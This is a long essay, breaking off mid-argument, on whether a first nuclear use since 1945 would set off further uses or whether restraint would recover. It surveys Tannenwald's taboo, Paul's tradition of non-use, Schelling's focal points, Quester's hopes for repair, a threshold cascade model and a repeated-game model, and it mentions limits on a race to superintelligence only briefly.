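# What a first nuclear use would do to nuclear restraint, and what that suggests about limits on racing to superintelligence

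## The taboo, the tradition and what a first use would test

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. This record of non-use held even as the world's arsenals grew to nearly 70,000 weapons in the 1980s. Few people at the start expected it to last. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo*, a book about why that did not happen, opens with his forecast.

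Scholars disagree about why no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and so about what would happen if someone did. Some expect that one nuclear strike would make further strikes more likely, while others expect states to draw back. Here "first use" means the next use of a nuclear weapon in war, and "second use" means any use after that. Strategists often use "first use" differently, to mean firing nuclear weapons before the enemy does. Proposals to limit a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, raise a similar question, because any such limit would have to survive the first open violation.

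### How non-use began

In 1945 the bomb carried no special stigma. About 86 percent of Americans polled shortly after the war approved of the bombings, and most generals saw them as a continuation of the air raids that had already burned down cities in Germany and Japan. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) cites American leaders who expected nuclear weapons to become accepted. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's top military officer, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. General James Gavin wrote two years later that they would "become conventional." The Eisenhower administration worked to bring this about, and in a policy document of October 1953 it told the armed forces to treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions."

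Other decisions pushed the opposite way. President Truman had refused to let the military keep the bombs, and in 1946 he put them under a civilian agency, with the president alone deciding on their use. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic weapons with poison gas and germ weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction. Hydrogen bomb tests from 1954 onward scattered radioactive fallout around the globe, a protest movement grew in North America, Western Europe and Japan, and American polls began to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had complained in 1953 that "we must manage to remove the taboo," but by May 1957 he was telling colleagues that world opinion was not ready to accept nuclear weapons in local wars. Each crisis that ended without a nuclear strike added to the precedent of non-use. After the Cuban missile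 crisis of 1962, governments began to write parts of the restraint into treaties.

Tannenwald concludes that powerful states did not simply design this norm for their own convenience, since Washington resisted it for most of the first fifteen years. The argument is persuasive about how the norm began but less conclusive about what sustains it, because Eisenhower and Dulles gave in to public opinion without ever sharing it.

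### Deterrence, taboo and tradition

The most familiar explanation for nuclear restraint is deterrence, the idea that states hold back because they fear nuclear retaliation. This accounts well for American and Soviet restraint toward each other from the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons began to threaten the United States. It accounts poorly for restraint toward opponents that had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, cites the United States in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991, Britain in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

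Nuclear weapons have also sometimes failed to deter states without them. T. V. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, examined Egypt's attack on Israeli forces in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Egyptian planners limited their attack to the occupied Sinai and expected Israel to use nuclear weapons only if its heartland were threatened. The Argentine junta considered a British nuclear strike and dismissed it, partly because it would turn world opinion against Britain. Paul relies in part on interviews from 1990, years after the events, and the Egyptian reasoning is as consistent with ordinary prudence about limited wars as with a taboo. Still, both governments relied heavily on nuclear restraint that they had no way to enforce.

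Tannenwald's answer is the nuclear taboo, a shared moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, which people hold because they find such use abhorrent. She distinguishes this belief from the record of non-use. She also calls the taboo a "bright line" and says that whoever crosses it, no matter how small the weapon, "is immediately in a new world." She concedes that the taboo is odd, since the states that observe it own nuclear weapons and openly prepare to use them.

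That oddity is central to the objection in Paul (2010), *Taboo or tradition?* A real taboo, he argues, forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have written strategies for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. Paul had used the word "taboo" himself in 1995, in what he called a figurative and loose sense. In place of a taboo, he proposes a more modest tradition of non-use. Leaders grasped how horrendous a nuclear attack would be and saw that the attacker's reputation would suffer, so that other states would trust it less, shun it or oppose it. They therefore deterred themselves, and over time this became a habit. Such a tradition lasts while states have more to lose than to gain from nuclear use, and Paul says they can alter it if circumstances compel them.

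Scott Sagan, another political scientist, holds a related view. According to a summary on the website E-International Relations, he stresses the danger of setting a precedent and describes a "tradition of prudence" that grew from recognition of how destructive the weapons are. The economist Thomas Schelling had popularized the idea of a tradition in the 1960s. In his Nobel Prize speech, he said preserving it was as important as extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

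### One president, three reasons to hold back

In late November 1950, Chinese troops entered the Korean War in force and threatened American and allied armies with disaster. On November 30, Truman told reporters that the atomic bomb was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide whether to use it. Pauly (2010), in *Containing the Atom*, says the statement was untrue, but the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, went to Washington in response to plead against using the bomb. Truman never used it in Korea, and the three explanations differ on why.

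Deterrence would explain Truman's restraint if he feared retaliation. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949 and might have joined a wider war. But it had little ability to strike the United States, and by Tannenwald's account of the discussions, Truman's advisers did not think Moscow would risk a global war at the time.

If the tradition held him back, he was weighing the harmful consequences of using the bomb. A State Department official warned that month that an atomic strike and a conventional one might achieve the same military result, but that the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different." Diplomats reported suspicions that the Americans would use such a weapon on Asians and not on Europeans. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that if a bomb failed to decide the battle, nobody would fear it afterward. The tradition was only five years old, so it could hardly have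 bound anyone as a habit, but officials already foresaw the consequences that Paul says gave rise to it.

If the taboo held Truman back, he thought using the bomb was wrong whatever he stood to gain or lose. Some of his own statements support this. The day after Nagasaki, he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombings and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible." He later recalled of Korea that he "could not bring myself to order the slaughter of 25,000,000." But such recollections tend to flatter the person recalling, and in April 1951 Washington gave General Matthew Ridgway authority to answer a major Chinese air attack from outside Korea with atomic weapons. An absolute prohibition would have ruled that out. Tannenwald herself argues that the norm was only beginning to emerge in Korea.

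The explanations are harder to distinguish when a leader has no scruples of his own. In 1969 President Nixon's staff planned a massive assault on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on supply routes, and Nixon cancelled it after huge protests. Tannenwald says the taboo worked on Nixon "instrumentally," because other people's revulsion could hurt him politically. On Paul's account, the same revulsion would simply be a threat to reputation. The crowds were also protesting against the war as a whole, so their protests are weak evidence about nuclear weapons in particular. Tannenwald sees the taboo working more deeply in the Gulf War, when the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said of nuclear use that "we just don't do things like that." However, the United States had ample conventional forces in that war and gave up very little by not using nuclear weapons.

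Most of this evidence comes from American archives and memoirs. Tannenwald thinks the taboo is widespread but probably not universal, and that some states may observe it only out of deference to others who believe in it. This matters because the next state to use a nuclear weapon may be one that never believed in the taboo.

### Two mechanisms under each label

Scholars commonly sort these explanations into "rationalist" ones, about consequences, and "normative" ones, about right and wrong. The political scientists Colleen Larkin and Stacie Goddard think these labels are too coarse, because each covers two mechanisms that can lead to opposite expectations. They outline this argument in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025) and make it at length in their paper "Nuclear Shibboleths".

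Rationalist accounts explain nuclear restraint through two mechanisms. Leaders may refrain because nuclear war would do unbearable damage, or because they find the adversary's threat to fire back credible. The two often go together, but a threat to destroy whole cities over a border skirmish is very hard to believe, even though carrying it out would be devastating. The United States, Russia and China have been acquiring small, accurate nuclear weapons. If the prospect of damage restrains leaders, these weapons make nuclear use more likely, since a strike and the reply to it would both do less harm. If credibility restrains them, the weapons make nuclear use less likely, because a threat to answer in kind is easier to believe.

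The normative side divides in the same way. One mechanism is the taboo itself, under which any nuclear weapon is abhorrent, whatever its size. The other is the protection of noncombatants, the principle that armies must not target civilians or kill them out of proportion to a military aim. Using most nuclear weapons would grossly violate this principle. Using a small one against a remote base might not, and someone who objected only to the killing of civilians would then have much less reason to object.

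Goddard adds that people do not just absorb norms and obey them. They argue over which one applies, and a government could claim that a small nuclear strike had spared lives which a long conventional battle would have taken. Scholars call this contestation: denying that a norm is valid or that it covers the case. A breach is the act of violating the norm, whatever anyone says about it afterward. A first user would quite likely do both at once. (Larkin also notes that surveys of the public have cast doubt on how firmly the taboo holds.)

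The choice of target could therefore matter a great deal. Tannenwald observes that a nuclear strike on warships at sea, or on troops in an isolated place, would not necessarily violate the laws of war. Such a strike would still break the taboo. Governments that had condemned nuclear weapons as such would have strong reason to condemn it, while governments that had cared mainly about civilian deaths might say little.

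### What could follow a first use

Four different things could follow, and it helps to keep them apart.

- The war itself could escalate. The victim or its ally might fire back, and the exchange might grow. This depends mostly on the forces and fears of the two sides.
- Other states could use nuclear weapons later, in conflicts of their own. If each breach makes further breaches by others more likely, the result is a cascade.
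- States without nuclear weapons could build them. Paul expects that many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty might do so once they had seen the weapons used to good effect, in order to deter an attack on themselves.
- States could return to general restraint. The usual word for this is restoration.

More than one of these could happen. A war could escalate terribly and leave every other government determined never to repeat it. Several more states could acquire nuclear weapons without using them. Escalation and proliferation are grave, but the dispute over the taboo and the tradition is mainly about whether other states would later use nuclear weapons too or return to restraint.

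Whether someone believes in the taboo or the tradition does not determine which of these outcomes they expect. Paul, who attributes restraint to the consequences a state would face for using nuclear weapons, warned in 1995 that a violation "without adverse consequences to the transgressor" could undermine the prohibition, and that a successful strike would give other nuclear states a strong argument for doing the same. But his account also supports the opposite forecast. If fear of the consequences created the restraint, then a strike that proved ruinous to the state that launched it would give all other states a new reason to maintain it.

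The taboo, too, could either fail or survive after a first use. Once someone has crossed a bright line, it may no longer stop anybody, as Tannenwald's talk of a new world suggests. But if the taboo is a belief about what is right, a single use would not refute it, even though that use would end the unbroken record of non-use. Paul himself points out that people break the taboo against incest even in tradition-bound societies, and those societies do not give it up.

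Some hold that one nuclear use would lead to more, because restraint depends on an unbroken record and later users could cite the precedent. Others hold that self-interest would restore restraint, because the dangers that kept states from using nuclear weapons would remain and everyone would be more aware of them. Still others hold that a moral norm can survive being broken if enough governments continue to treat the act as a crime. They disagree largely about whether the first user would appear to have gained and what other states would then do to it.

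## The case that one use would lead to more

The argument that one nuclear use would lead to more goes back to *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining first published in 1960. In an appendix on nuclear weapons, Schelling (1980) described non-use as a convention that each side keeps because it expects the other to do the same. He acknowledged a worldwide revulsion against the weapons but set it aside. He worried that once someone broke the convention, enemies in the next war could no longer count on each other to keep it.

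### Why no use is an easier limit than some use

When Schelling wrote, engineers were producing nuclear weapons small enough for local battles, and some planners regarded an accurate one as just another piece of artillery. Schelling granted that the physical difference from conventional weapons had become slight. But the planners were considering a weapon's effect on its target, and he wanted to know how two enemies keep a war limited while barely communicating.

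Schelling argued that warring sides keep limits by observing lines that both can recognize. His Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), gave an example from the Korean War. American aircraft never bombed air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombers came from North Korea. Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria would therefore touch their wheels down on a North Korean airstrip on the way to their targets. No treaty required this, but it kept both sides from crossing a focal point, a conspicuous line on which parties can coordinate because each expects the others to see it.

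Borders often serve this purpose, even where the land looks the same on both sides. An army that crosses a border has no obvious next place to stop, so the defender cannot tell how much more it will lose if it tolerates the crossing.

Schelling thought nuclear weapons presented the same problem, and that technical progress was making it worse. Designers could build them in almost any size and armies could deliver them in many ways, so there was no natural break between a permissible use and an impermissible one. He used a thought experiment to show what he meant by an obvious limit. Several people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons, in any detail they like, and win a prize only if all their answers match. An answer of "none" has a much better chance of matching than a ceiling of five kilotons, which would probably match no one else's answer because four or six would do as well.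 Schelling reported no results, and he granted that the exercise could not prove which limits would hold in a real war.

Schelling returned to the point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in passages that appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If the rule allows ten nuclear weapons, he asked, why not eleven? If it allows them only against troops in the field, how close may the nearest village be? He thought an army that claimed a single exception for a unique target, such as a bridge over the Yalu River between China and North Korea, would easily find a second target almost as compelling, and then a third.

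American officials and activists have reasoned in the same way about actual weapons. In the 1970s the Carter administration considered building the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and does relatively little damage to buildings. Opponents argued that because the bomb seemed less terrible, commanders would be tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, which would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. The administration did not go ahead with the bomb. Schelling considered the opponents' argument valid, though he left open whether it should have settled the matter. The episode is good evidence that people believed in a slippery slope, but it doesn't show whether they were right, because nobody used the bomb.

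### What a single use would change

Schelling concluded that the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons in limited wars "may disappear with their first use." He found it hard to imagine both sides trusting the limit as much in the next war after somebody had ignored it. A government that used a nuclear weapon when it was convenient could not then rely on the old distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons to restrain its enemies.

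A first nuclear use would weaken governments' expectations of restraint from each other. Today a nuclear-armed government fighting another can assume that its enemy will probably not use nuclear weapons, and that the enemy assumes the same of it. After a first use, neither assumption would be as safe. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling wrote that thresholds of this kind are fundamentally a matter of belief. If everyone believes that a war becomes more dangerous once a nuclear weapon goes off, governments will be reluctant to use one. But if someone does, the same belief will lead everyone to expect rapid escalation, and that expectation could make it more likely.

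The state under attack might also fire back for reasons that had little to do with the battle. Schelling's example was Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held. If the United States had defended it with nuclear weapons, China and the Soviet Union would have been contesting both the island and the role that nuclear weapons would play from then on. They might have answered with a nuclear strike that did nothing to help them take Quemoy, to avoid accepting a submissive position. Schelling also suspected that other wartime limits, such as those protecting naval vessels, might depend on the limit on nuclear use without anyone having noticed, and might disappear with it.

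Some of those who wanted to use nuclear weapons freely also thought that one use would make later uses easier to accept. In 1954 Secretary of State Dulles and Admiral Radford discussed atomic strikes to rescue the French garrison besieged by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu. Schelling, citing a history by former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, says they hoped both to save the garrison and to make the use of atomic bombs internationally acceptable. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that if Washington had wanted to be free to use the weapons, it would have had a strong reason to use them in Korea even without any military need.

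This is some of the better evidence for the cascade argument, because Dulles and Radford had strong reason to think carefully about how to end the restraint, and they settled on using the weapons once in favorable circumstances. But they never tried it, so they may have been wrong.

By the time of his Nobel lecture, Schelling was less certain. President Johnson had spoken in 1964 of "19 peril-filled years" without a nuclear attack, as if the record were an investment that no president should waste. Schelling wrote that "we do not know" whether the tradition could have recovered if someone had broken it. If Truman had used the bomb in Korea, the record might have meant little to Nixon in 1970. If Nixon had used it in Vietnam, Israel might have used nuclear weapons when Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal in 1973, as might Margaret Thatcher in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.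 Another use might have repeated the horror of Hiroshima and left a stronger taboo against the weapons, or it might have made them seem effective, especially against an enemy that had none.

This was a considerable retreat from what he had written in 1960, that breaking the tradition would largely discredit the limit "for all time." Some of his examples are also stronger than others. In 1973 Israel faced a surprise attack that at first seemed to endanger the country, and a recent American precedent might well have affected its decision. Britain retook the Falklands with conventional forces, and it is hard to see why an American strike in Vietnam would have led it to do otherwise.

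### Precedent, reciprocity and a small society of states

Tannenwald (2021), who believes there is a nuclear taboo, argues in *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* that any violation would by definition end a mere tradition, because a tradition depends on repeated behavior, precedent and reciprocity. Sagan, who prefers to speak of a tradition, agrees that a tradition is more delicate than a taboo. Fitzpatrick (2009), in *The World After*, reports Sagan's view that a tradition relies heavily on precedent and that a violation easily disrupts it.

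By definition, one nuclear strike would end the unbroken record of non-use. It does not follow that other governments would then use nuclear weapons, unless they had been holding back because of the record. Johnson's remark suggests that he was, at least partly. Truman can hardly have been in 1950, when the record was only five years old.

Reciprocity might do more to make one nuclear use lead to others. Tannenwald compares Sagan's tradition to what the political scientist Ward Thomas calls "convention-dependent" norms, which last only as long as both sides observe them. Once one side breaks such a norm, the other feels free to break it too and generally does. This is a good reason to expect a nuclear reply within the same war, but a weaker reason to expect nuclear use in a different one. If Russia used a nuclear weapon in Europe, India and Pakistan would not have broken the norm with each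 other, and each would still know that using a weapon could end the other's restraint. They might trust that restraint less because their expectations had changed, but neither would have released the other from its obligation.

Tannenwald thinks that even a taboo might not keep one violation from leading to more. The incest taboo survives its violations partly because most of them happen in private, in societies of millions of people who go on condemning them. A nuclear strike would be extremely public, and the society of states is small, with few ways to isolate an offender and prevent "contagion from spreading." Even a limited strike might therefore legitimize nuclear weapons for at least some kinds of conflict, which helps explain her remark that whoever crosses the line is immediately in "a new world."

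Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation diplomat, finds that phrase too sweeping. He writes that the consequences would be unpredictable, but that people can imagine at least some of them, and that a single bomb would probably upset the existing order much less than a massive attack or an exchange between two states. The small number of nuclear states could also strengthen the norm as well as weaken it. Tannenwald notes that rationalists think a small group can monitor and enforce a norm more easily than a large one. With only a handful of nuclear powers, each would know who had broken the rule and could watch what the others did next.

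### Does it matter why states hold back?

The political scientists Gibbons and Lieber concluded in *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (2018) that nuclear non-use is much more fragile than most analysts understand. They developed different predictions for a norm that rests mainly on moral logic and for one that rests mainly on strategic logic, then evaluated them using the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing, the closest comparison they saw.

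How readily one nuclear use would lead to more depends partly on why leaders hold back. If they think nuclear use is wrong, a breach will spread only if people come to regard it as less wrong, or become so frightened or angry that they stop caring. A breach could spread much faster if leaders' reasons are strategic, because new information is all they need to change course. They might learn that a nuclear strike can win a battle, that the retaliation was bearable, or that their own enemies are no longer likely to abstain.

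Some evidence suggests that conscience is the lesser barrier, at least in the United States. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) used a survey experiment and found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few signs of a taboo or of something people consider unthinkable. Their answers depended mostly on how useful the weapons would be militarily. If those answers are a guide, a strike that appeared to work would remove much of the public's objection to another. But people answering a questionnaire do not have to live with the result, and a president deciding whether to kill thousands of people may feel more reluctance than they do.

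Fitzpatrick argues that a small, careful strike would be more likely than an indiscriminate one to ruin the taboo permanently, because it would introduce "shades of grey." This fits well with Schelling's account of focal points. Governments could still reject all nuclear weapons without drawing distinctions if a city were destroyed, but after a small strike that killed few civilians, they would have to say whether such strikes were now permissible and, if so, how small they had to be.

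### A chain of thresholds

Whether one nuclear use would lead to more depends on how each state would react to what the others had done. The sociologist Mark Granovetter popularized simple models of such reactions in the 1970s, with a riot as his main example.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Suppose one of them uses a nuclear weapon, and each of the other eight has a threshold, which is the number of states that must have used nuclear weapons before it becomes willing to do the same. A state with a threshold of 3 becomes willing once three states have used them. Assume for now that every willing state acts.

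If the eight thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8, the first use is enough to make the state with a threshold of 1 follow. Two states have then used nuclear weapons, which is enough for the state with a threshold of 2. Each new user brings in the next, until all eight have followed.

If the state with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, no other state would follow the first use, because each would wait until at least two states had used nuclear weapons. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.625, and the other seven thresholds would stay the same, but only one state would use nuclear weapons instead of all nine.

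| Thresholds of the other eight states | What follows the first use | States that have used nuclear weapons at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Each new user brings in the next | 9 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | No state is willing to be the second user | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Three states follow, then the chain stops for want of a threshold of 4 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, but one of the eight fires back in the same war whatever its threshold | The reply makes two users, and all the rest follow | 9 |

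In the last row, the norm would have survived the first use, but retaliation destroys it. A state under nuclear attack may retaliate because it had promised to, or to stop the next strike, regardless of how many others have broken the norm. Its retaliation still adds to the count.

A first use could also lead more states to acquire nuclear weapons, which would make further use more likely. The Republic of Agora (2024) suggests that if one of the norms against nuclear testing, proliferation and use collapsed, others could follow. Fitzpatrick thinks that if Israel had used nuclear weapons in 1973, Arab states would have been more likely to acquire their own in the decades since. Adding one nuclear state with a threshold of 1 to the second row of the table would set off the entire chain.

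The assumption that every willing state acts is a large simplification. A state also needs a war, a target, and some reason to believe that a nuclear strike would leave it better off. Most nuclear states are rarely in that position. If the state with a threshold of 1 has no occasion to use a nuclear weapon for thirty years, the count stays at one for that time. Meanwhile, governments may change, and their thresholds may change too. A cascade might therefore take decades, with long quiet periods that looked like a return to restraint.

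Willingness to use nuclear weapons could also spread through all eight states without a second explosion. Governments may watch what their rivals are prepared to do as closely as what they have done. If one state rewrote its war plans after a first use and moved small nuclear weapons to the front, others might treat that as crossing the line and do the same. Anyone who judged only by whether nuclear weapons had been used again would think that restraint had returned, even though the states had only lacked an occasion to use them.

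Nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand, and governments have reasons to misstate them. They may exaggerate their readiness in order to deter an attack, or play it down to appear responsible. Soviet officials in the 1960s denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, while their government spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs. Schelling read this spending as a tacit admission that both sides might hold back. India promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but in 2003 it made an exception for replies to chemical and biological attacks, and Tannenwald sees its doctrine drifting further from the promise. She also writes that Pakistan's military plans provide for using tactical nuclear weapons if Indian forces overrun Pakistani forces. If Pakistan intends to follow those plans, its threshold is zero, since it would use nuclear weapons without a precedent.

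Leaders may not know their own thresholds until they face the decision. The long record of non-use doesn't reveal them either, because it would look the same whether the eight other states would never follow a first user or have only been waiting for someone else to begin. Scholars still debate how much noncompliance it takes to unravel a norm, according to an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. There may be no general answer, since in the model a single violation can have no effect or a total one depending on the attitude of one government.

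The numbers are invented, and the model omits much. It treats a warning shot at sea and the destruction of a capital as the same event. It also keeps every threshold fixed however the first use turns out, although an apparent success would probably lower the other states' thresholds and a catastrophe might raise them.

### What would break the chain

This argument depends very little on morality. Governments with no scruples could still observe a limit on nuclear weapons because each expected the others to, and the limit could still break down when those expectations failed. A state also needs no moral motive to fire back in order to avoid looking submissive, or to ready its weapons because it no longer trusts its enemy.

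Moral belief matters when governments far from the war decide whether someone else's strike permits them to use nuclear weapons too. For governments that regarded non-use as a convention, the strike does give permission, or at least shows that the convention no longer protects them. Governments that regarded nuclear use as a crime would need some further reason to follow, such as a belief that the first user had been justified. The prediction of a cascade is therefore easier to defend if non-use is a tradition than if it is a taboo. Those who expect a cascade even under a taboo have to rely on Tannenwald's fear that the society of states is too small to keep condemning what some of its members have done.

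The weakest part of Schelling's case is the idea that a first use would remove the focal point. "None" was the obvious limit because it was simple and no other number stood out. Both would still be true the day after a nuclear strike. If people played his prize game then, many would probably still write "none," or "no more." They would have lost confidence that others would observe the limit, which is serious, but they would not have to find a new one.

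The convention also began after two nuclear attacks, so in principle people could build it again. But Fitzpatrick warns that 1945 was a very different world, in which one country had a monopoly on the weapons and its leaders understood little about radiation. The convention took years to establish, and people would have to rebuild it among nine nuclear states, some of them perhaps already at war.

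How quickly confidence could return would depend on what happened next. *Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use*, a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, says the taboo is most vulnerable just after its first violation, and that the response can strongly influence whether the norm is irrevocably damaged or ends up stronger. In the threshold model, that response would need to persuade only the one or two states closest to following. But no one can tell in advance which states those are, so other governments would have to aim it at every state that might follow.

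## The case that self-interest would restore restraint

Most of the reasons to fear nuclear war would remain after a nuclear strike. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, attributes the long record of non-use to mutual vulnerability, fear of uncontrolled escalation and the tradition of non-use. A first use would break the tradition, but it would not give any country a defense against missiles, and it would probably make people more afraid of escalation. If vulnerability and fear of escalation are the main reasons for restraint, most governments would have good reason to keep holding back.

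This forecast requires only that leaders, even those with no moral scruples, see what happened to the first user and conclude that using nuclear weapons does the user more harm than good. That harm consists of damage to the user's reputation and the expected damage from the conflict escalating after the breach, including through retaliation.

### What a user stands to lose

Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, describes the costs that he thinks lead governments to deter themselves from using nuclear weapons. The hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s made the weapons' physical effects much harder to ignore. A nuclear strike would also damage the user's reputation by giving it a poor image, sending the wrong signal about its intentions and setting a bad precedent. Governments concluded that such powerful and unpredictable weapons were of little use for most purposes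 against non-nuclear states.

Scholars of deterrence usually use "reputation" to mean being known for carrying out threats. A reviewer of Paul's book, writing in *Contemporary Security Policy*, noted that Paul is more concerned with esteem. The leaders in Paul's cases worried less about the anguish of breaking a moral taboo than about antagonizing others, above all other states.

Protecting one kind of reputation can damage another. In a footnote to his 1995 article, Paul allows that defeat in Vietnam and Afghanistan may have hurt American and Soviet credibility as superpowers. Nuclear weapons might have averted those defeats, but using them would have damaged each side's efforts to win the allegiance of smaller states. He adds that fear of upsetting the balance between the superpowers may also have been a key factor in their restraint, so we can't tell from either war how much reputation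 mattered by itself.

An attacker would also have more tangible reasons for restraint. Fallout could drift over neighbors that were neutral or even allied with the attacker, and victory might not be worth having if it left much of the territory contaminated.

Their reputation for non-use also helped Washington and Moscow keep other countries from building the bomb. Paul calls the tradition partly "invented," meaning that the major powers deliberately created it to make their monopoly look legitimate. This may be the best reason in his work to expect restraint to recover, although he does not draw that conclusion himself. If another state used a nuclear weapon, the major powers would still want to prevent proliferation, and they would have an urgent new reason to treat the strike as an aberration.

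Some of the restraint Paul describes would be harder to preserve after a first use. Later decisions to refrain rested partly on earlier ones and on a desire to continue the practice, and a first use would weaken that motive. Paul considers it secondary. He ranks reputational consequences first and says that ideas about proper behavior mixed with them over the decades. But those consequences became more serious because scientists, strategists, peace movements and leaders of developing countries argued against the weapons. After a first use, their successors would have to make the case again, possibly against a government that was pointing to a victory.

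### What Paul and Sagan expect afterward

Paul discusses the aftermath of a first use directly in his 1995 article, but he does not forecast that the taboo would recover. He warns of imitation and proliferation. He does suggest that legal prohibitions backed by the threat of collective punishment could strengthen the taboo, but he offers them as a way to prolong non-use and does not say whether they would repair the taboo once it was broken.

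He was no more hopeful in the later *Taboo or tradition?*, where he warned that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons. These now included preventive and pre-emptive strikes, and action against rogue states and terrorist groups. The four governments had evidently judged that they could safely loosen their declared restraint before anyone had broken it.

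Sagan wrote the chapter on realist perspectives in Hashmi and Lee's *Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He approaches the subject as a realist, expecting states to follow norms only as far as their own power and security allow. On this view, a precedent is dangerous because other states might later follow it at the first user's expense. His belief that a violation easily disrupts a tradition suggests, if anything, that a first use would start a cascade.

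Still, concern about precedent could favor restraint even after a first use. People could treat one nuclear strike in eighty years as an exception, whereas two strikes by different states would start to look like a practice. With some of the thresholds in the table above, no other state followed the first user, but all the rest followed once there was a second. A government that understood this would have more reason to hold back after the first use than it had before. But if it thought its rivals had already decided to use nuclear weapons when it suited them, holding back would gain it nothing.

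### Quester on shock and repair

The political scientist George Quester comes closer to predicting a recovery. In *If the Nuclear Taboo Gets Broken* (2005), he considered what might follow if a war between two nuclear states, such as India and Pakistan, went nuclear. At worst, they would keep firing until one ran out of weapons or had no cities left. At best, a single detonation would shock both so badly that they immediately sought a ceasefire, and outsiders would only have to help them arrange it.

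His reason for hope is that nuclear deterrence appears to have worked. He argues that governments have been in awe of these weapons for decades, and asks whether the destruction of a city might therefore stop them "in their tracks." His counterexample is the First World War. Once the unthinkable had happened and the fighting had begun, neither the warring states nor outside powers could bring about a ceasefire, despite mass destruction by ordinary weapons. He thinks the United States may have entered that war more to end it than because it identified with one side.

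The comparison is imperfect, because the killing in that war mounted over months and years, and generals could always hope that the next offensive would succeed. A nuclear explosion would take a moment, and everyone would know that someone had crossed a line. But the war is still a good reason not to assume that horror alone will stop people from fighting. Quester also expects less shock if the detonation comes after a long conventional war that has already caused hundreds of thousands of casualties, which is when a desperate government might be most tempted to use a nuclear weapon. He considers it natural for the victim to hit back.

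He put the chance of no nuclear event before 2045, the centenary of Nagasaki, at three in five. If the risk is constant over the forty years from 2005, that implies about a 1.3 percent chance of an event each year. He does not explain his three-in-five estimate, so it is best taken as an informed guess. People he told usually thought it too optimistic, although many said they had not been thinking about the next nuclear use at all.

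Quester argues that the taboo could recover even if the war did not end quickly. If most of the world regards an act as unthinkable, he says, one instance would challenge that attitude but might not destroy it. He finds some encouragement in what happened after states broke other restraints in warfare. He thinks the taboo could even become stronger if the world punished the user and the user lost the battles and territory at stake, but he admits that any use would also make further use seem more thinkable.

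He defines a taboo as something people reject without weighing its advantages and disadvantages. But the repair he has in mind depends on that weighing, because it works by showing other governments that the country that used nuclear weapons gained nothing. So someone who believes in the taboo can still predict that self-interest would restore restraint.

The right response would depend on the kind of attack. Quester suggests that the world might do best not to count ambiguous cases, such as a bomb that scatters nuclear waste, as violations. If someone used a nuclear warhead to shoot down an incoming missile, killing few or no civilians, he thinks it might be important to reshape the taboo to permit such uses and condemn the rest. This second suggestion seems risky because it would replace "none," the limit that Schelling found easiest to agree on, with one that governments would have to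 negotiate just when they trusted each other least.

If two states were destroying each other's cities, outsiders might have to put stopping the war ahead of punishing whoever started it. That could save millions of lives, but it would remove much of the punishment that Quester's hope for the taboo depends on.

### Punishment that ends and punishment that doesn't

Game theory offers a way to check whether self-interest could support a return to restraint. In a simple model, two nuclear states each choose whether to use nuclear weapons in each of many periods. If both hold back in a period, each receives a payoff of 3. If only one uses them, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. If both use them, each receives 1.

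In a single period, each state would do better to use its weapons whatever the other did, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The prospect of losing something later makes restraint possible. The discount factor, d, measures how much a state values future payoffs. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today, and the same payoff two periods away is worth 0.81.

Suppose first that a breach ends restraint forever. A state that breaks restraint immediately gains 2, receiving 5 instead of 3. In every later period it receives 1 instead of 3, losing 2 each time. Discounted to the present, those losses total 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + …, or 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is worth keeping if that total is at least 2, which requires d to be at least 0.5.

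If both states use nuclear weapons for two periods after a breach and then return to restraint, the violator still gains 2 at first but later loses only 2d + 2d². The condition is then d + d² ≥ 1, so d must be at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. If the punishment lasts three periods, the condition is d + d² + d³ ≥ 1, and d must be at least about 0.54.

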